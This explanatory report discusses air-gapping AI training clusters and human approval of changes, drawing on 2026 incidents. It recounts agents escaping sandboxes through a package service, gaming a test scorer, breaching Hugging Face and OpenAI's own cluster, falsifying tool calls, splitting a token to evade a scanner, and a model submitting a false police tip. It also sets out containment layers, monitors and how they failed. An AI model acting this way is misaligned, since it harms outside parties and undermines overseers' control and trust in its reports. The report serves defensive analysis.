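# Air-gapping AI training and requiring human approval of code, data and configuration changes

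## What the proposals ask for

Air-gapping is an old computer security practice in which an organisation keeps a sensitive system off every outside network. Anything that enters or leaves must go through a controlled transfer, such as a disk that someone scans and carries in. In 2026, after several AI models had broken out of test environments, a number of AI researchers and security professionals called on companies to air-gap frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Related proposals would require an authorised person to approve new code, data and settings before they take effect in these systems.

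Air-gapping and human approval complement each other, because even a disconnected system needs new code, data and configuration settings, and somebody has to decide which ones to accept. But they guard against different things, and people use "air gap" for arrangements that vary widely in strength.

### What a training cluster holds, and what crosses its edge

A training cluster is the group of linked computers on which a company trains a model, together with their storage, networks and supporting services. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, specialised chips that mostly come from Nvidia. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives Meta's Llama 3 as a typical case: Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a model with 405 billion parameters. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. For practical purposes they are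 the model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. At two bytes each, Llama 3's weights would fill about 810 gigabytes. *ATTUNE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that speed up training runs (an agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code), reports 3.2 terabits per second of networking for each machine in its clusters. At that rate, a full copy of the weights could pass from one machine to another in about two seconds, so any control meant to stop a copy has to be at the cluster's edge.

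Training also relies on a lot of ordinary computing around the accelerators. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models for "sovereign AI", describes a platform with three parts. A primary cluster at a general cloud provider handles data preparation, evaluation software, file management and the services that everything else depends on. A cluster of accelerators at a specialised supplier does the training, with a local cache so that it fetches fewer files from elsewhere. A separate evaluation cluster runs the code that models write during tests. To disconnect the training cluster, this developer would have to cut off chips at one company from services at another, or first move those services inside the disconnected cluster.

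Quite a lot of material has to enter an air-gapped training system. It includes the training code, which engineers keep revising, and the software packages that code relies on, which are largely written by outsiders. Meta and several other developers define their training runs in one such package, PyTorch. Training data has to enter too. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well, also needs task environments. These include the task, the tools and files the model may use, and a grader that scores the result. The system also needs configuration, the settings that control how software, networks, permissions and training runs behave, and even a one-line change to these can open a network route.

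Less comes out of the air-gapped system than goes in. The outputs are the weights, the logs, and the metrics engineers use to check whether a run is healthy. The weights have to leave eventually because customers use the finished model on other machines. Unless all the operators work on site, some also log in from outside to start and repair runs, which sends data across the gap in both directions.

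*ATTUNE* isolates each agent in a fresh sandbox, a computing space that limits what the code inside it can reach. The agent can reach the cluster only through a broker, a go-between program that accepts that agent's own jobs, checks each job's specification and logs every request. An audit of 36 evaluation campaigns found that the sandbox and broker had refused every request for a file or cluster object outside the campaign. It also found that no agent had opened any of ten files in the training software that held ready-made recipes for the models under evaluation. The second result seems to have depended on the agents' conduct, because the broker let them read files in that software.

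### Three dangers

Most of the 2026 debate concerns models that act on outside systems. During RL and testing, a model often runs code in a sandbox. If the sandbox has a flaw, or somebody has left a connection open, the model can act on other people's computers. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Center for AI Safety, in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, warns that there may be many more such cases, because AI capabilities are advancing much faster than computer security, and robust containment will probably take years to build. Isolation is the main control against this, but approval can support it. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, the cases that Anthropic and Meta disclosed were caused by test environments that had stayed online by mistake, which a second person checking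 the network settings might have noticed.

Outsiders may also steal the weights. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by Lahav, a security specialist from Pattern Labs, and Nevo, of the American research institute RAND, counts nation-states among the likely attackers. A thief who runs the model on their own hardware can remove the developer's safeguards. Isolation also matters against theft, but it has to keep attackers from getting in through staff logins, storage services or software updates. Denying the model internet access closes none of those routes. Approval can help too, for instance through a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to agree before anyone exports the weights.

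Someone could also tamper with the training itself. An employee, an intruder with an employee's password, or a model working as a coding agent could change the training code, add poisoned examples to the data, or alter a grader so that it rewards the wrong behaviour. The resulting model might have a flaw that nobody finds for months. Air-gapping does little to prevent this, because the harmful change either starts inside or arrives with a legitimate delivery. The relevant control is the approval gate, a technical block that stops a change until an authorised person approves it. The approver needs to know where the material came from, and some developers already promise to keep the necessary records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider's commitment to track the source, processing steps, storage location and access permissions of its data. The incidents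 that set off the 2026 debate all involved models reaching outside systems, so the argument for guarding against tampering rests more on anticipated risk than on public cases.

The controls also depend on each other. An approval requirement does little if changes can reach the cluster without going through it, and isolation closes those other routes. But an isolated cluster with no approval requirement still accepts whatever someone carries in.

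### Four degrees of isolation

"Isolated" can mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

1. **Filtered internet.** The model can reach the internet, but only through a filter that passes approved destinations. Its containment is as good as the filter and as good as every destination on the list.
2. **Offline training.** Models have no route to the live internet, while the cluster may keep outside links for its staff, storage or software updates. OpenAI says that it trains its frontier models this way. Everything depends on the internal separation between the model's sandbox and the links that remain.
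3. **A cluster with no internet link.** No machine in the cluster connects to the internet directly. The cluster may still connect to the company's internal network, where other machines do, so an attacker (or a model) needs at least one more step.
4. **A physical air gap.** The cluster has no network link to anything outside it, the company's own systems included, and all material crosses by controlled transfer.

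Filtered internet and offline training restrict what the model can reach. The two stronger arrangements restrict what the whole cluster can reach, which also makes the weights harder to steal. A company that moves from filtered internet to offline training could considerably reduce the chance of another incident like the Hugging Face one, but its weights would be about as easy to steal as before. None of the four arrangements does much about an authorised insider who edits a grader.

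Technical documents use "air gap" loosely. *Thomson* describes its evaluation cluster as "air-gapped and firewalled", with sandboxes that have no egress (no data can leave them by network) and no route to internal systems. This isolates the model strongly, but a firewall filters traffic on a link, so some link presumably exists, and a strict reader would not call the cluster air-gapped. The provider's framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses the term even more loosely. It puts "air-gapped" in quotation marks and applies it to partitions inside deployed systems that protect against unintended network calls and against intruders moving from one environment to the next. Academic designs use the term more strictly. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard describes a proposal by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali for Guillotine, a hypervisor (the software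 layer between programs and hardware) that would treat an advanced AI as potentially rogue. The description pairs "air-gapped" with hardware-enforced separation and fail-safes modeled on those of nuclear power plants.

### The calls of July and October 2026

Security professionals were the first to ask for the strict version, a true air gap. Alspach (2026) interviewed several of them for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, a report of 30 July in the trade publication CRN, which explains a true air gap as dedicated infrastructure with no physical connection to the internet or to other IT systems. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, argued that an ordinary sandbox is no longer enough because agents will look for weaknesses in each layer of containment and move to the next: "You need true air gap so that these agents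 can't jump." Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl thought that developers should "definitely" consider an air gap, and wondered whether the industry ought to slow down. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology pointed to his own company's test centre as a safe place for such work. All three work for firms that sell security services, and Konrad was more or less advertising one, so their support should carry somewhat less weight. They were discussing testing, and the article does not extend the idea to training clusters.

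The scientists' open letter followed on 13 October. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported around 400 signatories that day. By 19 October, Infocom counted 499, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped pioneer the neural networks behind current AI. In iXBT's Russian technology report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said that fears about models breaking isolation during tests were the direct reason for the letter.

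dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* lists the three recommendations in the signatories' letter, which has no legal force. First, organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should adopt high-assurance containment at once and "initially default to air gapping". Second, governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise containment methods that, unlike an air gap, allow a model some outside access. Third, organisations should report containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

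The signatories want such models disconnected only "initially", until there is an agreed safe way to connect them, and the proposed body is meant largely to bring about that agreement. For models that stay online in the meantime, Infocom reports, the signatories want developers to weigh each permission against how unpredictable the model's behaviour is. According to Главком's *Вчені закликали обмежити ШІ*, a Ukrainian report, the call to disconnect applies to models that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, not to every AI tool. The recommendations set no threshold for how good at this a model must be. They also cover deployment, which is a large demand because many of the uses customers pay for need a connection.

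The signatories' own definition, quoted in Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn*, is only "airgapping (disconnecting from the internet)". A cluster with no internet link would meet that definition even if it stayed on the company's internal network, and a company might claim that offline training does too. Press reports describe the isolation differently. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes the models as "physically cut off from the internet". In dpa-AFX's version, the isolation can be physical or logical, meaning that software and settings separate the systems while the cables stay in place. In iXBT's version, it must be physical and cover all external networks. These are different engineering projects with very different costs, and a company that announces it has followed the letter could mean almost any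 of them.

Critics have disputed the explanation of the incidents more than the definition. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports his view that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk from AI. The signatories concede much of this. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their description of some breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The two sides would need to settle whether competent engineering is enough. If the sandboxes failed because people configured them carelessly, careful filtering or offline training should hold, and a physical air gap is more than is needed. If capable models will sooner or later find a flaw in any connected sandbox, as Sidhu believes, only removing the connection helps. Toby Walsh, an AI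 researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed, does not take a side. In UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, he calls the incidents so far relatively minor and thinks that cutting the test environment off from the internet could have prevented the Hugging Face case. He treats the international reporting mechanism as the key proposal and compares it to independent investigations of air accidents.

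### Where human approval comes in

The letter's three recommendations do not mention human approval of code, data or settings, and neither do the experts in Alspach's article. No prominent document appears to propose both isolation and approval. The package combines separate proposals from people with different worries.

The call for human approval comes partly from the debate about AI systems that do AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites an international group of scientists who have called for a red line that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval. The concern is partly about speed, and the paper also cites a joint report in which the American and British AI safety institutes list a "rapid pace of change in AI development" among the risks. The red line would be a narrow rule for a training cluster, because it covers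 changes an AI makes to itself but not a human engineer's edits to a configuration file. It would apply whether or not the cluster had a network link. The broader idea that someone other than its author should review each change before it goes live comes from software engineering, where code review has been routine for decades.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes closest to combining air-gapping with human approval of changes. It describes how parties that distrust one another could check each other's AI development. Developers would report AI systems during and after training, and would give an independent body cryptographic commitments to every saved version and its intermediate training data. These commitments fix a file's contents without revealing them. Each system would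 also have to be on an approved list before anyone used it, even inside the company. When a commenter on LessWrong asked whether the scheme would forbid training across several data centres, the reply called this a tricky case, because the links between sites carry enormous traffic and are hard to secure. It suggested treating each cluster as an "island" whose incoming and outgoing traffic must be fully explainable. Such an island would still have network links, so it would not be air-gapped, and the scheme requires approval for whole AI systems rather than for individual changes. An engineer could change the training code or swap a dataset during a run without approval, though the commitments would leave a trace for an inspector to find later.

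## How test and training environments failed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills offline, in roughly the sense given above. Separate network controls blocked the sandboxes from connecting directly to the internet, but the models could reach a package service that was connected to it. The models needed software packages for their work, and OpenAI did not want the sandboxes to fetch them from public sites, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloaded packages and passed them on. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI identifies this service as the agents' main way out to the internet.

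### How the package service became a way out

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to make the package service fetch them and failed, but left a stray file behind. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file wrote a note in the service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given many of its sandboxes the same login to the service, which allowed them to write files.

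By 26 May agents had found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the service, and they shared what they learned through the notes. Because this happened during RL, the leak could change the model as well as endanger outsiders. OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs behind the model that led the July attack and found that the model probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on, and was sometimes rewarded for it. Before the July tests, the model had already trained in an environment where agents could leave each other messages and reach the internet.

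People at OpenAI saw signs of this several times. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the service out, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. A rebuilt version came online on 6 July, and testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them should have led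 to an earlier response.

The rebuild removed the shared login and fixed the known flaws, but agents could still connect to the package service, a complicated program with internet access. On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. The firewall blocked the attempt as designed, but the agent got out through the package service instead.

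### The attack on Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it applies to customers' use, to measure what the models could do at full strength. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than its public products allow, and the longer an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the board.

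Much of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but they sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

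The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the explanation that they were searching for solutions. Either way, the agents were trying to score well on a test, and nobody had told them to attack a company.

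On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected more logins. They went from access to a single server to administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours.

METR's account has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and, because the records were so long, used AI agents for much of the reading. They describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public material, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where indicated in the text. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the training runs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. So the evidence about the behaviour of the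 agents under investigation is partly independent, while the explanation of which boundary failed comes from OpenAI, with some checking by the security firm CrowdStrike.

### What an earlier alert could have done

Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the breach began. On 20 July, investigators at the two companies found that they held some of the same stolen logins.

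OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system checks an agent's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. The claim is plausible, since many agents wrote openly that they were attacking a real company. But OpenAI made this assessment after the event, when it already knew the details. The agents had reached the internet three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so an alert could have come in time to protect Hugging Face but after the sandbox had failed.

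Agents can also tamper with the records that monitors depend on. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the cases it saw were small trials, and the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. Still, a monitor that read only the commands would have received some false ones.

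It is more doubtful that anyone would have acted, because responders understood much of the problem on 27 June and still let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That rule might have helped more on 27 June than a better detector.

### The compromise of OpenAI's own cluster

Agents also attacked the systems on OpenAI's side of the boundary. On 9 July, one agent replaced a trusted software image in the package service with its own version, which any machine that requested the original could have received. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. If one had, agents would have been tampering with the test from inside, through the same channel OpenAI used for legitimate software.

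On 19 July agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported the sandboxes' virtual machines. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and by 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. The alert came before most of the damage, but the response was too slow to prevent it.

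An air gap at the outer edge of this cluster would not have prevented the takeover, because the agents were already inside, but it would have made some steps harder. The agents had adapted published attack code for a publicly known flaw, and without an internet connection they would have had to write it themselves. This would probably have delayed them rather than stopped them, since they had shown in the preceding weeks that they could find unknown flaws unaided. The gap would have been more useful later, when the agents created network connections that could have exposed part of the internal system to the public internet.

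Separating sandboxes and services within the cluster contains this sort of attack, because controlling one does not give the attacker control of the rest. Much of OpenAI's redesign is devoted to this separation.

### Other escapes at OpenAI

An OpenAI model had got past a sandbox before the July attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The contest's instructions were to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its results there. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission. The leak harmed nobody, but it could not be undone because other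 contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

A scanner once blocked the same model from passing along an access token (a kind of password), so the model disguised the token in pieces and reassembled it afterwards. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Human approvers face the same problem if they see only one action at a time.

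In September OpenAI published six more incident reports, which the Romanian news agency Mediafax summarises in *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. In one case, a misconfigured file system prevented agents working together on a spreadsheet from opening one another's files, so they uploaded the spreadsheet to a public website and shared it from there. In another, an internal model looking for revenue data tried access keys that strangers had left exposed online, and OpenAI discovered this ten days later. An internal fault, or a task with no legitimate solution, seems to be enough to make a persistent agent look for a workaround outside its environment.

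The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that on 20 September, two months after the July attack, an agent in a training run bypassed the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. The known consequences were slight compared with July's. But OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its network controls, and a gap in one supporting service had again let an agent out.

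### Environments left connected by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for cases in which its model, Claude, had reached the internet and attacked a real target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three such incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the environment.

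In the most serious incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

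Anthropic argues that the false statement about internet access contributed to the harm because the models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. This argument is fairly convincing for the first stages of each attack, but weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Someone needs to check that a model is isolated before the developer tells it so.

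OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models, also operating on the false assumption that it was offline, had broken into a real website during a test in the same environment at Irregular. One supplier's error had exposed two developers' models to the internet, and isolating the developers' own clusters would not have prevented this.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's search also missed a separate batch of transcripts. The company found them in August because it was preparing material for METR, an outside body that was about to look at the records. They showed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

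An approval gate would have caught the open connection only if the reviewer had tried to reach the internet from inside the environment. Neither company knew about the connection, so a reviewer who read only the intended settings would have seen an offline test and approved it. Anthropic says this kind of check, together with live monitoring, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

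### Tests with internet access switched on

In a test that began on 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, let agents attack a simulated network. It deliberately gave them live internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a human attacker would. AISI told the agents which simulated systems they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet.

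AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. OpenAI attributes two to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing. In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the test, and contained the activity within about an hour.

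Requiring approval of the configuration would not have helped here, at least if the approver had shared AISI's aims, because the internet connection was part of the design. AISI had a reasonable purpose, since a test without the internet may underestimate what an attacker could do with a model, and a developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. A narrower list of permitted sites would have reduced the risk while keeping some of the realism.

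Ordinary web access can also cause trouble outside hacking tests. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says their real-world impact was minimal.

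On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar submitting forms. The police learned of the tip's origin only in October and called the delay "unacceptable". A network filter would probably not have caught the tip, because a web form on a permitted site looks much like other traffic. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during the testing phase of training.

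### Which control would have stopped each case

These cases partly support both sides of the argument between LeCun and the security professionals. Ordinary care would have prevented the break-ins from Irregular's environment. At OpenAI, agents found previously unknown flaws in a sandbox that the company had tested, which is closer to what Sidhu predicted. However, the company had chosen a design that left an internet-connected service within the agents' reach.

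The answers in the table are inferences from the published accounts. "Offline" covers tests as well as training, and "approval" here means that a second person checks the network settings before the run starts.

| Case | Offline training or testing | Physical air gap | Approval of the configuration | Faster detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July | Only if the package service had also been offline | Yes | Possibly, if the reviewer had traced what the package service could reach | Probably, if responders had then stopped the runs |
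| OpenAI's own cluster, 19 July | No, though agents would have lacked published attack code | No, because the agents were already inside | Unlikely, because agents exploited software flaws and gained administrator rights | Only with a faster response, since the alert came hours before the shutdown |
| OpenAI model's post to GitHub | No, because the sandbox already blocked outside access and failed | Yes | Unclear | Possibly, since the model needed about an hour to get out |
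| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Only if address lookups had been closed off too | Yes | Possibly, if the reviewer had tested the filter | Unlikely to stop the first query, but could limit what followed |
| Break-ins from Irregular's environment | Yes, if someone had checked that it really was offline | Yes, at Irregular's own site | Yes, if the reviewer had tested the connection | Would have limited the harm |
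| UK AISI test, July | Yes, but the test would have been less realistic | Yes, at the same cost | No, because AISI intended the connection | Partly, since containment took about an hour once AISI noticed |
| Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October | Yes for tests, but not for internal work that needs the web | Yes for tests, with the same exception | Unlikely where web access was intended | Could have prevented repeats, but not a single form submission |

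## Training and testing without live internet access

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it now trains its frontier models, and does most of its testing, without live internet access. Agents instead use what the company calls an "offline world", a large store of saved and indexed web pages. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says research needs its own safeguards because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI will keep the policy until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not described those safeguards.

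At least one OpenAI training run was already offline before the escape of 20 September, although several news reports present offline training as a response to it. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the September model found "a way outside of this offline world". Offline training had therefore already failed once when OpenAI announced it, and the newer part of the policy is to strengthen the barriers around the offline environment.

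*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes a standard OpenAI set for itself, that it "must always be able to prevent" a frontier model from gaining "unauthorised, arbitrary access" to the live internet. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* says OpenAI always has that ability, but the original states a requirement, not whether OpenAI meets it. The standard is also narrower than a ban on all contact, because an agent that gets one short question out through a gap has gained unauthorised access but perhaps not arbitrary access.

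### Learning to browse on saved pages

An offline agent still has a browser, a coding environment and tools for operating a computer. Suppose its task is to find out when a particular bridge opened. The agent types a query, and a search program returns a list of saved pages from the index. The agent opens one, follows a link to another and gives an answer, which a grader scores. Training then makes the choices behind good answers more likely. The model has to learn how to word a query, which result to open and what to do when two pages conflict. It can learn this about as well from saved pages as from live ones. Saved pages may even work better, because RL compares many attempts at the same task and the pages stay the same across attempts.

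OpenAI's models have to learn to do more than search, since many of them will power agents such as Dots, which browse and use apps for customers. Infocom reports that OpenAI uses simulated web environments alongside the saved pages.

An older objection from online discussions of AI safety is that isolated training is practically impossible for such systems, because a model has to be online to learn to query the web, ask users for feedback or write code that calls outside services. The offline world largely solves the problem of querying the web. Code that calls outside services is harder, because the developer has to build a stand-in for each service, and the model learns only the behaviour that the developer thought to copy. User feedback is harder still. A developer can replay recorded feedback or have another model play the user, but neither is the same as a person who can get annoyed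 or change their mind, so the objection still has some force where people are involved.

Saved pages also go out of date, and some pages are missing. OpenAI offers its customers a similar feature, a ChatGPT search that draws only on indexed and cached pages. It recommends the feature for research on stable subjects, but not for people who need up-to-the-minute information, a guaranteed web address or evidence fit for an audit. The training store may be larger or better, but any store will have these gaps to some degree. It also contains no real accounts or people who can react, so a model cannot find out how an actual bank or shop responds to an unusual login. In an offline world, Claude's false murder tip would not have reached any police force, as intended, but the model would also have learned nothing about how a police force responds.

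Missing pages can lead an agent to escape. The agent that got out on 20 September had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and it started looking for other routes when its search tool returned nothing useful. If the answer to a task isn't in the store, a persistent agent can finish the task only by escaping. Developers therefore have a safety reason to check beforehand that each task can be solved offline.

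A more speculative worry is that a model trained on copies of websites, where submitted forms reach no one, might act as if real websites were copies too once customers use it. In tests at Irregular, models that had been told they were offline mistook real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first. It is not known whether offline training has a similar effect.

A developer could instead let agents read the live web but not change anything on it, though this approach has a poor record. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, reports that OpenAI's agents used a live German wiki to coordinate despite read-only controls. Every request for a live page sends information to someone else's computer, and the developer does not control what that computer does with it, whereas a request for a saved page stays within the developer's own systems.

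### From the sandbox to the perimeter

The agent might write a command to fetch a page from a real website instead of using the saved pages. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* lists the safeguards against this: restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity controls, traffic filters, a network divided into segments, and systems that halt a run when they detect dangerous activity.

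The model only produces text. Other software runs its commands in the sandbox, where the innermost barrier is a container. A container limits which files a program can see and which requests it can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent's command should fail here because the container has no route to the website. That depends on the kernel handling every permitted request correctly and on somebody having configured the container properly.

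Containment used to depend on the models' behavior too. OpenAI says that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction. On the contest task described earlier, those models gave up on posting to GitHub, while the newer one kept trying until it found a flaw. If nothing had ever got out of a sandbox, the reason may be that no persistent model had been run in it.

If the agent breaks out of the container, it is still inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes control of that kernel does not control the physical computer. For example, Diario TI describes a public notice from February 2026 about a flaw in Kata Containers, open-source software that wraps containers in virtual machines. The flaw let a user inside a container gain full control of the virtual machine, but there was no known way to reach the host or other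 containers from there. A flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, could still let an agent escape to the host.

An agent that escapes its virtual machine can run code on the host, the physical computer, which other sandboxes may share. The network and cloud perimeter is then the remaining barrier. Traffic filters limit which destinations the host can reach, segmentation blocks it from most other machines, and identity controls require a login with limited rights for each service. Even if all of these work as intended, the agent can still get out if a permitted service is flawed, as the package service was in July.

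OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes controls designed so that taking over one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. With such controls, the agents in July would have needed another flaw besides the one in the package service. But a month later, the September agent got out through a single wrong setting in the address-lookup service. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks there and limited lookups to approved addresses and record types.

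Monitoring runs alongside all of these barriers and uses considerable computing power. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. Severe alerts go to staff. Monitoring does not physically prevent anything, so its value depends on how quickly a person or an automatic system stops the run. On 20 September the monitor detected the agent within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and the run continued until a person cancelled it about two and a half hours later.

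Part of the argument for having several layers is that an agent is less likely to get through all of them than through one. If an agent had a one in a hundred chance of getting through each of three layers, and the chances were independent, it would get through all three about once in a million attempts. The real chance is probably much higher, because a flaw that one agent finds will usually work again, and agents that can exchange messages can share it. Layers also have parts in common, such as the shared login that made the message board possible before July. Extra layers still help, because each additional step an agent needs to get out gives the monitors more to notice.

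### The links that stayed open

Diario TI reports that running and monitoring experiments requires some outside connections, and OpenAI does not claim to have disconnected its clusters. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation not feasible for now.

The connections serve ordinary purposes. Engineers need metrics to follow a run, authentication services check which person or program is asking for access, and logging services copy activity records to another location. The logging connection is hard to give up because it is also a safeguard. If the only record of an agent's actions is on a machine the agent has taken over, the agent can alter it.

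With these links, the arrangement is offline training as this report uses the term, not an air gap. Data constantly passes between the cluster and outside systems through programs that must read and process whatever arrives, and any of those programs could have a flaw. An agent that got past every internal barrier in OpenAI's cluster would have several possible network paths to the outside, while in an air-gapped cluster it would have none.

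In an earlier essay on securing AI infrastructure, OpenAI called "airgap" an "underspecified term" that plays down the compromises of running a service that has to be online. It preferred flexible isolation that lets AI systems work separately from untrusted networks. That position is reasonable for a product with customers, but less convincing for a training run, which has none. Staff and monitoring systems do still need to see what the run is doing.

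### What OpenAI's own agents found

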